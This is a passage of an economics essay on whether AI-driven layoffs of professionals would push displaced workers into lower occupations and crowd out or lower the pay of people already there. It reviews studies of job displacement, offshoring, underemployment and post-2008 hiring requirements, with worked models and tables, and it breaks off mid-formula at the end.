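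Workers lost more pay the more their new occupation differed from their old one. Robinson's earlier work with Maxim Poletaev found that workers who changed occupation but kept using much the same skills lost little more than those who stayed in the same occupation. Only those whose new occupation required substantially different skills lost much more.

Displaced workers became better at finding similar work over the period. Among men who changed occupation after a plant closure, the share who moved a distance of less than 1 rose from 41% in the 1984 survey to 53% in the 2000 survey. But the share who changed occupation at all also rose, from 59% to 64%. The average distance rose again after the 2008 crisis, but only modestly, at least up to the 2010 survey.

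### Why people who choose to move are a poor guide

About one in five American workers changed occupation each year from the 1970s to the 1990s, by the usual estimate. Most of these moves have little in common with a layoff, so this much larger group is a poor guide to where displaced professionals will go. It includes, for example, programmers who become development managers and nurses who leave for better-paid jobs in hospital administration.

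Robinson applied the same skill scores to a second government survey, which records every change of occupation from one year to the next, whatever the reason. Among people who changed occupation, the distances in the two surveys were nearly the same, but the directions differed. In the second survey, the intelligence score rose by about 0.05 for both men and women. A forecaster who used all occupation changers as a model for laid-off workers would get the distance right but wrongly conclude that laid-off workers stay at the same skill level or move up slightly.

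Forsythe (2018) found that workers who had not lost a job also often moved to lower-ranked occupations, both within firms and between them, and that those who did tended to have been among the lower earners in their old occupation. Among displaced workers, nearly a third moved up, and those who had been badly paid for their occupation were the most likely to move down. Citrini's product manager, who earned $180,000 before she became a driver, is probably not typical, because the people who fall are more often those whom employers already valued less than their colleagues. Part of the gap in pay between people who fall and people who stay would have opened up even without a layoff, so Huckfeldt's comparison overstates how much the fall itself lowers pay.

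In *The U-shapes of occupational mobility*, Groes, Kircher and Manovskii used government records on the entire Danish population to see who leaves an occupation and where they go. In most occupations, the lowest and highest earners are the most likely to leave. The low earners tend to move to occupations that pay less on average, and the high earners to occupations that pay more. The exceptions are occupations whose productivity is changing fast, where mainly lower-paid workers leave if productivity is rising steeply and mainly higher-paid workers leave if it is falling steeply.

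This finding weakens the case for the cascade. If AI made human translators much less valuable, the Danish pattern suggests that the best-paid would leave first, usually for higher occupations. The others would mostly remain translators on falling pay, and would not compete for jobs in shops or warehouses. But Groes and colleagues describe moves of every kind, and many people can choose when to leave an occupation that declines gradually, so the result is a poor guide to what happens when an employer closes a whole department.

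*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* follows Swedish workers in occupations that shrank sharply because of new technology and compares them with similar workers in other occupations. Between 1986 and 2013, workers in the declining occupations lost about 2–5% of average cumulative earnings. Those who had started near the bottom of their occupation's pay range lost considerably more, partly through unemployment and time spent retraining. Another Swedish study, Ek's *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline* (2025), distinguishes generalists, whose best alternative occupation suited them nearly as well as their own, from specialists, whose best alternative was much worse. Generalists were far more likely to leave routine work, and their wages then grew about as fast as those of similar people who had never done routine work. Most specialists stayed, and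 their wages grew more slowly.

When an occupation declines slowly, much of the harm is to people who stay in it. Layoffs lead to more moves into lower occupations. AI may cause fewer of these moves if firms stop hiring and let the work shrink as people retire.

### When the job survives and the worker no longer fits it

Technology can also push people into lower occupations without reducing the number of jobs in higher ones. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, studied this using nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. For each occupation, they calculated how much the share of advertisements asking for computer or software skills rose between 2007 and 2017. They then used the government's surveys of displaced workers to see whether people from occupations where this share rose more did worse after losing a job.

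Braxton and Taska had usable records for 6,742 displaced workers. Earnings after displacement were about 3.4% lower for workers whose old occupation had a rise in computer requirements one standard deviation above the average (a standard deviation measures how widely occupations vary). The estimate was nearly the same for workers under and over 45, for men and women, for people with more and less education, and for those who found work within seven weeks and those who took longer. Seven weeks is too short for skills to fade much, so the workers who found jobs that quickly had probably fallen behind while they still had their old jobs.

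Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. Their summary for general readers, the Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, attributes this result to people who left the most exposed occupations.

Their model explains why the average worker can lose from a technology that raises pay. Suppose that new software makes analysts more productive but also harder to replace with people who cannot use it. A displaced analyst who can use the software finds another analyst's job and earns G more than before. One who cannot must take a job in a lower occupation and earns L less. If π is the share of analysts who cannot use it, the average displaced analyst loses money when

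π × L > (1 − π) × G, which is the same as π > G/(L + G)

If the gain is $5,000 and the loss is $20,000, analysts lose money on average when more than one in five falls short.

Among people who changed occupation, nearly 80% of those from the fastest-changing occupations moved to one with lower computer requirements, compared with 30% of those from the slowest-changing. Some of this gap may arise because the fastest-changing occupations are mostly in fields such as engineering and finance, where computers were already important, so more occupations had lower computer requirements than higher ones. But Braxton and Taska also found that workers from fast-changing occupations were more likely to move to a lower-paid one. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Goldman Sachs found a similar move into more routine work among people displaced by technology since 1980.

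The occupations that these workers left were not in decline. On average, the fast-changing ones kept the same share of employment between 2007 and 2017, and their pay rose faster than other occupations' pay. Other workers had taken over the analysts' work. If some of them came from lower occupations, their departures offset some of the arrivals, and the lower occupations had fewer extra workers than the number of displaced analysts would suggest. A cascade requires the higher-level jobs themselves to disappear, and Braxton and Taska's data do not show what happens in that case.

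### Office work that moved abroad

Offshoring, in which firms buy work from abroad that people in the home country used to do, removed jobs. Most research on it concerns factories, but from the 1990s companies also bought programming, accounting and customer service from India and China. For the first time, educated American workers had to compete with foreign workers who were also educated but were paid much less. This competition is the closest past parallel to what people fear from AI.

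Liu and Trefler (2011), in *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, estimated how ten years of rising service imports from China and India affected American workers. Moves to lower-paid occupations increased by 17%, so for every 100 people in the affected work who would otherwise have moved down, 117 did. Moves to higher-paid occupations increased by 4%. Moves from work into unemployment rose by 0.9 percentage points, which they call large. People who stayed in their occupation lost 2.3% of their earnings, which they call tiny.

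Offshoring increased downward moves much more than upward ones, which is consistent with the evidence on layoffs. The effect of moving on workers' pay is harder to determine, because people sort themselves into occupations according to what they are good at. Suppose two programmers each earn $80,000, but one is struggling and would earn $70,000 next year in any programming job. If that person becomes a support technician at $70,000, a comparison with the other programmer shows a $10,000 loss, even though the person would have earned the same by staying in programming.

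Liu and Trefler estimated the effect on pay in two ways. Assuming no sorting, a downward move was associated with a 13.9% fall in earnings and an upward move with a 12.1% rise. Allowing for sorting, neither effect is statistically significant. The true loss in earnings from moving down may be anywhere between the two estimates. The size of that loss matters to the people who moved, but less to the cascade, which depends on how many workers enter the lower occupation.

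The published version of the study, by Liu and Trefler (2019), covers only unaffiliated trade, meaning services that American firms buy from foreign companies they do not own. It leaves out, for example, programming that an American bank moves to its own office in Bangalore, so its estimates probably understate the total effect of offshoring.

*Estimating the Impact of Trade and Offshoring on American Workers* (Ebenstein, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) combined data on trade and offshoring by industry with surveys of individual American workers from 1984 to 2002. It measured each worker's exposure to foreign competition by industry and by occupation. Only exposure by occupation had a significant effect on wages. A machinist whose factory closes may find the same kind of work in another industry, but changing industry will not help if every industry needs fewer machinists.

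Ebenstein and colleagues concluded that globalization had pushed down wages largely by moving people out of well-paid manufacturing jobs into other sectors and occupations. People who changed occupation because of trade lost 12 to 17 percentage points of real wages. That is close to Liu and Trefler's 13.9%, and to the extra 13% that Huckfeldt found laid-off workers lost when they moved to a lower occupation instead of returning to their own. Similar results across different causes, periods and methods offer some reassurance, though sorting may have raised at least the last two figures.

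Danish evidence supports the view that occupation matters more than industry. Traiberman (2019), in *Occupations and Import Competition*, modelled how Danish workers choose occupations and estimated that occupations account for 57% of the differences in how workers fared, and industries for 16%. In the short account *Spotlight Research Faculty*, Traiberman notes that identical workers would earn the same everywhere if they could change occupation freely, but that pay differs widely between occupations. Something must therefore be stopping people from moving to the better-paid ones.

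Traiberman argues that workers who change occupations face a fixed cost of moving and also lose the skills they built up in their old occupation. Ignoring those skills makes the fixed cost look three times as large as it is. Suppose experienced welders earn $50,000 and experienced electricians earn $60,000, but a welder who switched would start as a novice electrician on perhaps $42,000. Staying a welder is then sensible even if the fixed cost is low. An economist who compared only the experienced workers' wages would see few welders switching and might conclude that the fixed cost is high.

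Experience that has no value in other occupations keeps people in their own while they still have a choice, which limits how many move down in the cascade. Those who lose their jobs and cannot find similar ones start the new occupation without useful experience, so they compete mainly with other beginners. A former accountant who looks for hotel work competes with people applying for a first job at the front desk much more than with the manager who has run the desk for ten years.

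### What happened to the people already there

These studies mainly cover workers whom offshoring or technology affected directly. They seldom show what happened to people already in the jobs those workers entered. Liu and Trefler's stayers, for example, were people who remained in an exposed occupation, such as programmers who kept programming. That group does not include shop assistants whose employers started to receive applications from former programmers.

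The usual method also tends to hide any harm to workers already in the occupations that displaced workers enter. To find the effect of offshoring, economists compare exposed workers with similar workers who are less exposed. If displaced workers move into the less exposed occupations and lower wages there, the comparison group is affected too. For example, if offshoring lowered programmers' pay by 5%, and their arrival in technical support lowered technicians' pay by 2%, a researcher comparing the two would report a loss of 3% for programmers and none for technicians. The Swedish research on declining occupations has the same weakness. So a small estimated effect on exposed workers could mean that the shock did little harm, or that the harm spread widely.

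Ebenstein and colleagues come closest to an exception, because their measure of exposure by occupation covers everyone in an occupation, including people in industries that never faced foreign competition. When factories need fewer bookkeepers, those who leave may compete with hospital bookkeepers for jobs. But this competition is within one occupation, and it does not show that lower-paid workers such as waiters or cleaners ended up with lower wages.

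Other studies measure employment at each pay level after a shock but do not track wages there. Keller and Utar (2023), in *International Trade and Job Polarization*, used linked employee and employer records from Denmark to study the end of import quotas as China joined the World Trade Organization. Import competition reduced employment in mid-wage occupations. Job polarization is a shift of employment from the middle of the pay scale to both ends. Where it happens, low-paid work grows as displaced workers arrive, so it can absorb them more easily.

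### How large the AI shock might be

Offshoring affected fewer people than many expected. According to the NBER's *White Collar Jobs and the Rise of Service Offshoring* (2012), a digest of Liu and Trefler's paper, at least twice as many American jobs were exposed to service imports as there were jobs in all of manufacturing. Yet moves into unemployment rose by less than one percentage point over ten years. Exposed jobs are those that foreigners could do, and most of them stayed in the United States.

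Forecasts for AI are much larger. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs, quoted in the Miami Herald, estimated that 15 million Americans, or 9% of workers, would have to leave their positions and find new jobs. The bank had previously estimated 6–7%, or about 11 million, according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. The 9% is ten times Liu and Trefler's 0.9 points, but the two are not strictly comparable, because the 9% includes everyone who would lose a position, while the 0.9 points include only additional moves into unemployment.

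About 2.5 million Americans are displaced from their jobs in an ordinary recent year, so 15 million is six years' worth. If AI displaced that many over ten years, the yearly number would rise by 60%. Over three years, it would triple. The speed matters at least as much as the total, because faster displacement means employers must find room for more people at once. Huckfeldt also found that people are more likely to move to lower occupations, and lose more when they do, if many others are out of work.

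If the proportions from past layoffs held, roughly 2.6 million of the 15 million (1.6% of the American workforce) would end up in lower-paid occupations, and about a million of those (0.6% of the workforce) would be in a lower broad group. As with Citrini's few hundred thousand, the effect on pay would depend on how many of them went into the same few occupations.

Those proportions could easily be too low for AI. Robinson's distances show that displaced workers in the past mostly found jobs similar to the ones they had lost. But AI may reduce hiring in the same few years for programmers, technical writers and financial analysts, who would otherwise turn to one another's occupations. If the share of re-employed workers who moved down doubled from 27% to 54%, their number would rise from 2.6 million to more than 5 million. Past recessions raised that share by only three percentage points,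 but vacancies for analysts return after a recession, while a drop in hiring caused by AI may last.

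## How overqualified applicants displace others in hiring

If a laid-off accountant and a school leaver apply for the same job at a hotel's front desk and the hotel hires the accountant, the layoff has also kept the school leaver from getting that job. But the school leaver may get it if the manager suspects that the accountant will leave within months. The number of others who lose out therefore depends both on how many people move down, perhaps 2.6 million under the Goldman Sachs forecast, and on how employers choose.

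Barnichon and Zylberberg (2019), in *Underemployment and the Trickle-Down of Unemployment*, built a model of the labour market on the assumption that an employer with several applicants always hires the most productive one. They call this ranking.

### What ranking does to other applicants

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how much ranking matters. Suppose a town has 100 vacancies for work that needs no degree, and 100 non-graduates looking for jobs. Each applies for one job at random, because nobody knows where the others are applying. Some vacancies attract several applicants and some attract none. If vacancies attract q applicants on average, the share that attract exactly a applicants is close to

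qᵃ × e^(−q) / a!

Here q is 1, so e^(−1), or 37%, of the 100 vacancies get no applicants. Employers fill the other 63, so 63 of the 100 non-graduates find work.

Now suppose that graduates also apply, h of them for each vacancy, and that employers rank them first. A non-graduate gets the job only if no graduate has applied for it and the employer then picks that person from among the non-graduates. The chance is

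e^(−h) × (1 − e^(−1))

With 25 graduates, h is 0.25 and a less-skilled worker's chance of getting the job falls from 63% to 49%. In a 2014 draft of their article, Barnichon and Zylberberg give the chance that a less-skilled worker is the only applicant, which is e^(−1−h) in this notation. The chance of getting the job follows from the same assumptions.

The damage depends on how employers choose, as the table shows for the same 100 vacancies.

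| Who applies, and whom employers prefer | Non-graduates who find work | Graduates who find work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 non-graduates only | 63 | – |
| 25 graduates as well, employers prefer non-graduates | 63 | 8 |
| 25 graduates as well, employers pick at random | 57 | 14 |
| 25 graduates as well, employers prefer graduates | 49 | 22 |

Even employers with no preference for graduates hire fewer non-graduates, because more people are applying. When employers rank graduates first, the loss more than doubles, from 6 jobs to 14. This is still less than one job lost for each graduate hired, because 8 of the 22 graduates who find work fill vacancies that would otherwise have stayed empty.

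Another 25 graduates would lower non-graduates' chance of being hired from 49% to 38%, a smaller fall than the first 25 caused, because some of them would be competing with graduates who had already moved down to the same job market.

### Why a graduate would apply for a lower job

Underemployment is a puzzle for economists who assume that employers pick applicants at random. Under that assumption, graduates who accept lower pay should at least find a job faster. According to the draft, graduates who started a job that needs a degree earned 29% more than similar graduates who started one that needs no more than high school, yet both groups took about as long to find work. Barnichon and Zylberberg calculated that if a job seeker has a 30% chance each month of finding a lower-level job, random hiring would require the monthly chance of finding a graduate job to be about 4%. That implies two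 years of unemployment, but the actual average was 17 weeks.

When employers rank applicants and put graduates first, lower-level jobs can be easy for a graduate to get but hard for most other applicants.

In the model, each worker chooses one of two markets and applies for one job there. Pay depends on who else applies for that job. A sole applicant gets a share β of what the job produces. If a graduate competes only with non-graduates, the employer could hire one of them instead, so the graduate gets a share β of only the extra output a graduate would produce. If two or more graduates apply, they bid each other down to the lowest pay they would accept, which the simplest version of the model sets at zero. A non-graduate earns more than this minimum only as the sole applicant.

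Suppose β is one half. A graduate produces $200 a day in a graduate job and $130 in a lower one, where a non-graduate produces $100. With n graduates per vacancy in the graduate market and h per vacancy in the lower one, where there is again one non-graduate per vacancy, a graduate can expect

- in a graduate job: ½ × 200 × e^(−n)
- in a lower job: ½ × e^(−h) × [130 × e^(−1) + 30 × (1 − e^(−1))] = 33.4 × e^(−h)

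The first term in the square brackets covers the case where no non-graduate has applied for the job, and the second covers the case where at least one has. Graduates move to the lower market until the two amounts are equal. With 100 graduates, nobody moves down if there are at least 92 graduate vacancies. The next table shows the results for fewer vacancies.

| Graduate vacancies | Lower vacancies | Graduates applying for lower jobs | Non-graduates who find work |
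|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 100 | 0 | 63 |
| 75 | 100 | 10 | 57 |
| 56 | 100 | 25 | 49 |
| 56 | 75 | 17 | 44 |

Between the second and third rows, a quarter of the graduate vacancies disappear and no lower ones do, yet eight fewer non-graduates find work. This is the simplest form of the cascade, and the closest to what people fear from AI.

The last row is more like a recession, in which both markets lose a quarter of their vacancies. Even so, more graduates apply for lower jobs than in the second row. Scarcity hurts graduates less in the lower market, because only other graduates can beat them to a job there. This is why underemployment rises in recessions in the model. If the number of graduates applying for lower jobs had stayed at ten, 48 non-graduates would have found work instead of 44. So most of the non-graduates' losses here come from the missing lower vacancies, and a smaller part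 from the extra graduates.

Job losses in lower occupations do not affect higher ones in the same way. If the lower market alone lost a quarter of its vacancies, the number of graduates applying there would drop from ten to two or three. The rest would go back to competing for graduate jobs, an option non-graduates don't have.

The tables hold vacancies fixed, but employers may post more when they expect better applicants. Barnichon and Zylberberg let employers add vacancies until the expected profit from another one just covers its cost. They conclude that the first graduates to arrive still lower the expected pay of the less skilled, and that only a large inflow can raise it. But the draft's formula for employers' profit contains a sign error and does not match the pay rules described above. With the sign corrected, employers post about 135 vacancies instead of 100 when the same 25 graduates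 apply. Of the non-graduates, 59 find work, compared with 63 when no graduates apply and 49 when vacancies are fixed. The non-graduates' average expected pay rises by about 8% because more of them are sole applicants.

That result holds only if each extra job is worth as much as the last, as if a hotel could always fill another room at the same price. It also takes time, so the figures for fixed vacancies are probably the better guide in the first year or two after a wave of layoffs.

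Graduates and non-graduates need not apply to the same employers. *The Collapse of Human Capital Ladders in Recessions* (2026) describes a model in which workers with different skills apply to different firms and aim lower in bad times. Nobody in that model loses a job to a better-qualified rival at the same firm, so a researcher who looked only for such competition would miss the downward movement.

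### How well the model fits

Underemployment rises in recessions. The American Economic Association's *Understanding "underemployment"* (2019), a summary of the published article, reports that 38.5% of US college graduates were working in lower-skilled occupations in 2008 and 41.5% in 2012. This was an increase of about three million people, almost half the increase in unemployment over the same years. Underemployment lagged unemployment by five to eight quarters. Most of the underemployment existed before the recession, so a high rate is not in itself a sign of job losses in higher occupations.

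To test the model against this record, Barnichon and Zylberberg estimated how many people were competing for each opening. For 2006 to 2012 they combined counts of online job ads with survey data on unemployed people's previous occupations, and they extrapolated back to 1976 from the national ratio of job seekers to openings. They chose the output of each kind of worker in each kind of job so that the model reproduced average pay. The simulated underemployment rate then rose and fell about as much as the real one.

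They also simulated what would have happened if the share of graduates looking for lower jobs had never changed. Graduates' expected income would have been 23% more volatile, and less-skilled workers' expected income 15% less volatile. Looking for lower jobs lets graduates pass some of their income volatility on to less-skilled workers. But the comparison keeps vacancies at their actual levels, and it measures how much incomes vary, not their average level.

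The pay data support the model less clearly. In the simulation, recessions widen the gap between graduates' pay in the two kinds of job and shrink the premium they earn over non-graduates in lower jobs. The table compares these results with the actual wages of new hires.

| | Model, all years | Model, recessions | Data, normal times | Data, recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates' extra pay in a graduate job | 38% | 43% | 28% (39% unadjusted) | 37% (21% unadjusted) |
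| Graduates' extra pay over non-graduates in lower jobs | 31% | 27% | 15% (29% unadjusted) | 14% (32% unadjusted) |

Both gaps move in the direction the model predicts after adjustment for age, sex, state and occupation, but in the opposite direction before it. The adjusted estimates for recessions are also too imprecise to rule out no change. The model's premium over non-graduates is about twice the adjusted figure, which suggests that the model exaggerates how much more graduates are worth in lower jobs.

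Two simplifications in the model probably also matter. First, workers leave a job only by losing it, whereas in the data underemployed graduates move straight to a graduate-level occupation more than twice as often as they become unemployed. Second, all graduates are equally able, but Forsythe found that the people who move down after a layoff tend to be those who were already badly paid for their occupation. Employers in lower occupations may therefore see less difference between them and other applicants than the model assumes.

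The best evidence for ranking comes from an experiment by Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo, who sent fictitious job applications to real employers. Each advertisement received two stronger and two weaker résumés, which differed in education, among other things. Barnichon and Zylberberg reanalysed the experiment and found that the stronger résumés drew a reply about 1.5 percentage points more often, when the average reply rate was 4.4%. Employers do prefer better-qualified applicants, but they are far from always choosing them. In the first table, actual hiring would fall between the rows for random choice and ranking.

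### Will the accountant stay?

The most common objection to the idea that displaced professionals will crowd out other applicants is that employers may avoid overqualified people for fear they will leave within months. The résumé experiment addresses only part of this objection, because the stronger résumés belonged to applicants who were just somewhat better qualified than their rivals. An employer who prefers an office assistant with a degree may still be wary of hiring a former finance director for the job.

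The manager's worry is partly justified. About 1.2% of underemployed graduates moved to a graduate-level occupation each month between 1980 and 2013, or roughly one in eight over a year. But they were less likely than their less-educated colleagues to become unemployed, at 0.5% a month against 0.8%. Barnichon and Zylberberg cite evidence that overqualified workers are less satisfied and more willing to quit, but add that this hardly raises their separation rate above their colleagues'. But Barnichon and Zylberberg's own separation figures count only moves into unemployment, and a restaurant owner worries more about losing a waiter to a better job.

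Whether the risk outweighs the benefit depends on how much it costs to replace somebody. Let g be the extra output per month that the employer gets from the graduate, after paying any higher wage. Let K be the cost of finding and training a replacement, and let s be the amount by which the graduate's monthly chance of leaving exceeds the other applicant's. Hiring the graduate pays if

g > s × K

If s is one percentage point, a replacement cost of $2,000 adds $20 a month to the expected cost of hiring the graduate, and even a slightly better worker is worth the extra $20. If the job takes a year to learn and a replacement costs $20,000, the graduate has to be worth $200 a month more. Ranking is therefore most likely to hold despite the objection in jobs that people learn quickly but do better with more education, such as reception, sales and routine office work. It is least likely to hold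 in trades with long training, or in jobs where a degree makes no difference to the work, because g is then close to zero and any risk of quitting counts against the graduate.

The risk that an overqualified hire will quit depends on the jobs available in higher occupations. Underemployed graduates moved to graduate-level jobs slightly less often in recessions, at 1.05% a month compared with 1.21% in normal times. A former accountant whose old occupation is shrinking permanently has less to go back to than one who lost a job in an ordinary slump. So employers' fear that such hires will quit protects other applicants least when job losses in higher occupations are permanent, as many of those caused by AI might be.

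### What employers asked for after 2008

Employers can also favour graduates by asking for a degree in the job advertisement. Two groups of economists used the same company's database of online advertisements to study how this practice changed after the recession of 2007–2009, and they reached different conclusions.

*Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2015) covers 74 occupations in the middle of the skill range, such as administrative assistants, security guards and medical assistants, in 2007, 2010 and 2012. Where local unemployment was one percentage point higher, the share of job advertisements requiring a bachelor's degree was 0.5 points higher, and the share requiring at least two years' experience was 0.8 points higher. At that rate, the national rise in unemployment between 2007 and 2010 would correspond to increases of 2.2 and 3.5 points, respectively. In a later version,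 Modestino and colleagues estimate that the growing number of job seekers accounts for roughly 30% of the total rise in requirements over those years.

High unemployment and rising requirements could have a common cause, such as the decline of a local industry. To address this, Modestino and colleagues used the return of American troops from Iraq and Afghanistan. Between 150,000 and 250,000 veterans a year joined the civilian workforce from 2009 to 2012, on a schedule set by military strategy rather than the local economy. Many were qualified as logisticians, but few as occupational therapy assistants. Employers raised their requirements for logisticians but not for therapy assistants. This is good evidence that an increase in qualified applicants is enough to make employers choosier, even if the work hasn't changed.

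*Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2016) uses nearly 100 million job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 to compare metropolitan areas that the recession hit hard with areas that it hit lightly. It predicts each area's losses from the industries the area had before the recession, so that local changes in population don't distort the comparison. By 2010, the share of advertisements with an education requirement had risen 5.4 percentage points more in the hard-hit areas than in the others. All of this difference arose within occupations, so a change in the mix of jobs advertised doesn't explain it.

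Job requirements rose more in areas the recession hit harder, and 76% of that difference remained in 2015, after unemployment in the two kinds of area had converged. If employers had only been taking advantage of desperate applicants, the difference should have disappeared as unemployment fell. In Detroit, which the recession hit hard, requirements for education and experience rose nearly 10 points more than in Pittsburgh, and they stayed high after unemployment in both cities had returned to its old level. Firms that raised their requirements the most had also invested more in computers and other equipment. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession pushed firms to reorganize around new technology, and that the jobs themselves came to need more skill.

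Their explanation matters for the cascade because a non-graduate who cannot do the data analysis a sales job now involves would have lost out to that change in the work even if no displaced professional had applied. Requirements rose most in clerical, administrative and sales work, and wages there grew modestly in the hard-hit areas compared with elsewhere. That growth could partly be an effect of averages, as at the care company that hired better-paid former office workers, but it still counts against the idea that newcomers lower pay in the jobs they enter.

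The two groups disagree about how much of the rise was opportunism. The economist Martin Hart-Landsberg, summarizing the published version of *Upskilling*, writes that employers lowered their requirements again as unemployment gradually fell. Hershbein and Kahn argue in a footnote to an earlier version of their paper that this pattern relies heavily on a small dip in 2012 and largely vanishes when later years are included. In the 2020 article, Modestino and colleagues report that their result holds when they compare advertisements for the same job title at the same firm, so different firms entering the market can't easily explain it.

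The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Modestino and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in education requirements to the number of job seekers. In Hershbein and Kahn's data, about a quarter of the gap in those requirements between hard-hit and other areas had closed by 2015. The measurements differ, but both are consistent with a minority of the rise being temporary and most of it having some other cause. Employers gave both kinds of reason. In a 2013 survey of 2,200 employers that Modestino and colleagues quote, 58% said the state of the labour market let them hire graduates for work that used to need only high school, and 55% said they hired more graduates because the work had changed.

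Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to who gets hired, because employers can prefer graduates without asking for a degree and low-skilled jobs are underrepresented online. Direct tests have to look at the people firms hire. Barnichon and Zylberberg say one such study, of staff turnover in firms by Gautier, van den Berg, van Ours and Ridder (2002), gives some support to the idea that unemployment passes down to the less educated.

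Unemployment figures are also consistent with crowding out. From 2007 to 2012, the rate rose by 6.4 points among Americans without a college education and by 2.3 points among graduates. But vacancies seem to have fallen further in lower-skilled work than in graduate work, so some of this gap would have appeared even if no more graduates had applied for lower-skilled jobs.

### How far down the graduates went

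Abel and Deitz (2017), of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied the jobs that underemployed recent graduates took between 2009 and 2013. Equitable Growth's *Underemployment for recent U.S. college graduates* reports their finding that most of these graduates were in jobs that made some use of their skills and paid more than the jobs of people the same age without a degree.

Similarly, in the advertisements that Modestino and colleagues collected, requirements rose sharply for business specialists, purchasing agents and several kinds of middle manager, but little or not at all for waiters, hotel desk clerks and people who arrange displays in shops. Huckfeldt's displaced workers also tended to move only slightly down the occupational ladder. Together these results suggest that crowding out after a recession is strongest one or two levels below graduate work, in offices and sales departments,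 and weak in restaurants and hotels.

This does not rule out an effect on the lowest occupations. Someone who loses out on an office job to a graduate has to look elsewhere, and may apply to a restaurant instead. Barnichon and Zylberberg describe a similar process, in which each group pushes the next one further down. But the model they solve has only two markets, and neither the job advertisement data nor the study of graduates tracks the people who were not hired.

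### What fades with recovery and what lasts

Several effects of a recession should fade on their own as vacancies return. Fewer graduates apply for jobs in lower occupations, and employers who had raised their requirements because they could may relax them. Abel and Deitz found that underemployment among recent graduates was mostly temporary and that most moved on to jobs that used their degrees.

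Underemployment lasts longer among graduates of all ages. About 1.7% of underemployed graduates leave underemployment each month, either for a better occupation or for unemployment, which implies an average stay of around five years. Barnichon and Zylberberg also cite a study of school leavers in which about 40% of those underemployed at the start were still underemployed seven years later. Other applicants therefore face some of the extra competition well after unemployment has come down. But a graduate who has been in a job for three years is no longer competing for vacancies, so the pressure on new applicants depends more on how many people are still entering lower occupations than on how many remain in them.

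The share of recent graduates who were underemployed had also begun to rise before the recession started in late 2007, and it kept rising until mid-2014, five years after the recession ended. Individual graduates were leaving underemployment while new ones took their places. The recession cannot explain a rise that began before it, which is one reason Beaudry, Green and Sand instead propose a fall in demand for skilled work after 2000 as an explanation.

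Hershbein and Kahn found that in the areas the recession hit hardest, the employment rate of people with at least some college education fell only a little and soon caught up with the rate elsewhere. The rate for people with a high school diploma or less fell further, and in 2015 it was still about one percentage point lower than elsewhere. If employers had merely been choosing among too many applicants, that gap should have closed when the extra applicants found better jobs. It is easier to explain if the jobs had changed by then and employers no longer wanted the people they used to hire for them.

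## How wage losses spread to other workers

When a hotel hires a former accountant instead of a school leaver, its existing front-desk staff are worse off only if the extra applicants allow employers to pay less. How much less they pay depends on how many people move into the occupation, how fast demand for the work is growing, and how employers and existing workers respond to a change in pay.

### The wage on the receiving rung

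Let s be the percentage that newcomers add to the labour available in an occupation, d the percentage by which demand for that labour grows over the same period, and w the percentage change in the wage. Both s and d are measured at the old wage.

Employers want less labour when it costs more. If η is the elasticity of demand, without its minus sign, the labour they want changes by d − ηw percent. (*The AI Layoff Trap* uses the same letter for something else, the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover.) Incumbents offer more labour when it pays more, by working longer hours or by staying in the occupation instead of leaving it. If ε is their elasticity of supply, the labour on offer changes by s + εw percent. The wage settles where the two changes are equal:

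d − ηw = s + εw

w = (d − s)/(η + ε)

The top of the fraction is the gap between the growth in demand and the number of arrivals. If the two are equal, the wage doesn't change. The bottom measures how easily the market absorbs a gap. It is small when employers need about the same number of workers at any wage, as a hotel needs one person at the desk, and when existing workers have no better job to go to.

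The table applies the equation to the earlier case of 30,000 people who move into an occupation with a million workers. Here s is 3, and d is 0 because demand doesn't grow. The last two rows show what happens when the wage cannot fall far enough.

| Elasticities | Wage change | Incumbents who leave | People without work |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1.5, ε = 0 | −2% | 0 | 0 |
| η = 0.5, ε = 0 | −6% | 0 | 0 |
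| η = 0.5, ε = 0.5 | −3% | 15,000 | 0 |
| η = 0.5, ε = 0.5, wage can fall only 1% | −1% | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Any, wage cannot fall | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |

A minimum wage, a union contract or an employer's reluctance to cut pay can keep wages from falling. Employers then want only d percent more labour while s percent more is available, so a number of people equal to s − d percent of the workforce go without work. These may be the newcomers or the people employers would otherwise have hired, depending on how employers rank them. Workers can therefore lose out even when a study finds no fall in wages.

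The change w is relative to what the wage would otherwise have been, so a negative w may mean a smaller raise rather than a cut. The limit on cutting pay matters only when the loss is larger than the raise workers would have received, so it matters more when newcomers arrive quickly. If the same 30,000 people arrived over ten years, they would slow pay growth by a fraction of a percentage point a year, and few existing workers would have their pay cut.

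Both terms in the gap are hard to measure. A former accountant who does the work of 1.2 ordinary receptionists adds 1.2 workers to s, but fewer accountants will apply if receptionists' wages have already dropped. Demand can shrink because displaced professionals spend less, or it can grow, as it has for many kinds of service work.

The equation also covers only one occupation. In the third row of the table, 15,000 incumbents leave, and most of them will look for work in other occupations. Estimating what happens to wages there requires a model that covers every group of workers at once.

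### Competition for tasks

*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) models an economy in which producing anything requires many tasks, and firms give each task to whichever group of workers or type of machine does it most cheaply. A group's task share is how much of the economy's work goes to that group. If its task share falls by 1%, its wage falls by 1/λ percent before anything else adjusts. Here λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily firms use more of one task when another becomes expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo set λ at 0.5, so a 1% fall in a group's task share lowers its wage by 2%.

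When firms automate some of a group's tasks, the group's wage falls. At the lower wage, the group becomes the cheapest choice for some tasks that other workers do, so firms reassign those tasks to it. This reverses part of the group's wage loss and lowers the wages of the workers who lost the tasks. Those workers then become cheaper and take tasks from others. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the changes in other groups' wages ripple effects.

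A grid called the propagation matrix, Θ, adds up all these rounds. The entry θ in row g and column j gives the change in group g's wage for each 1% that group j would have lost if nobody had reassigned any tasks. The formula is

Θ = (I − J/λ)⁻¹

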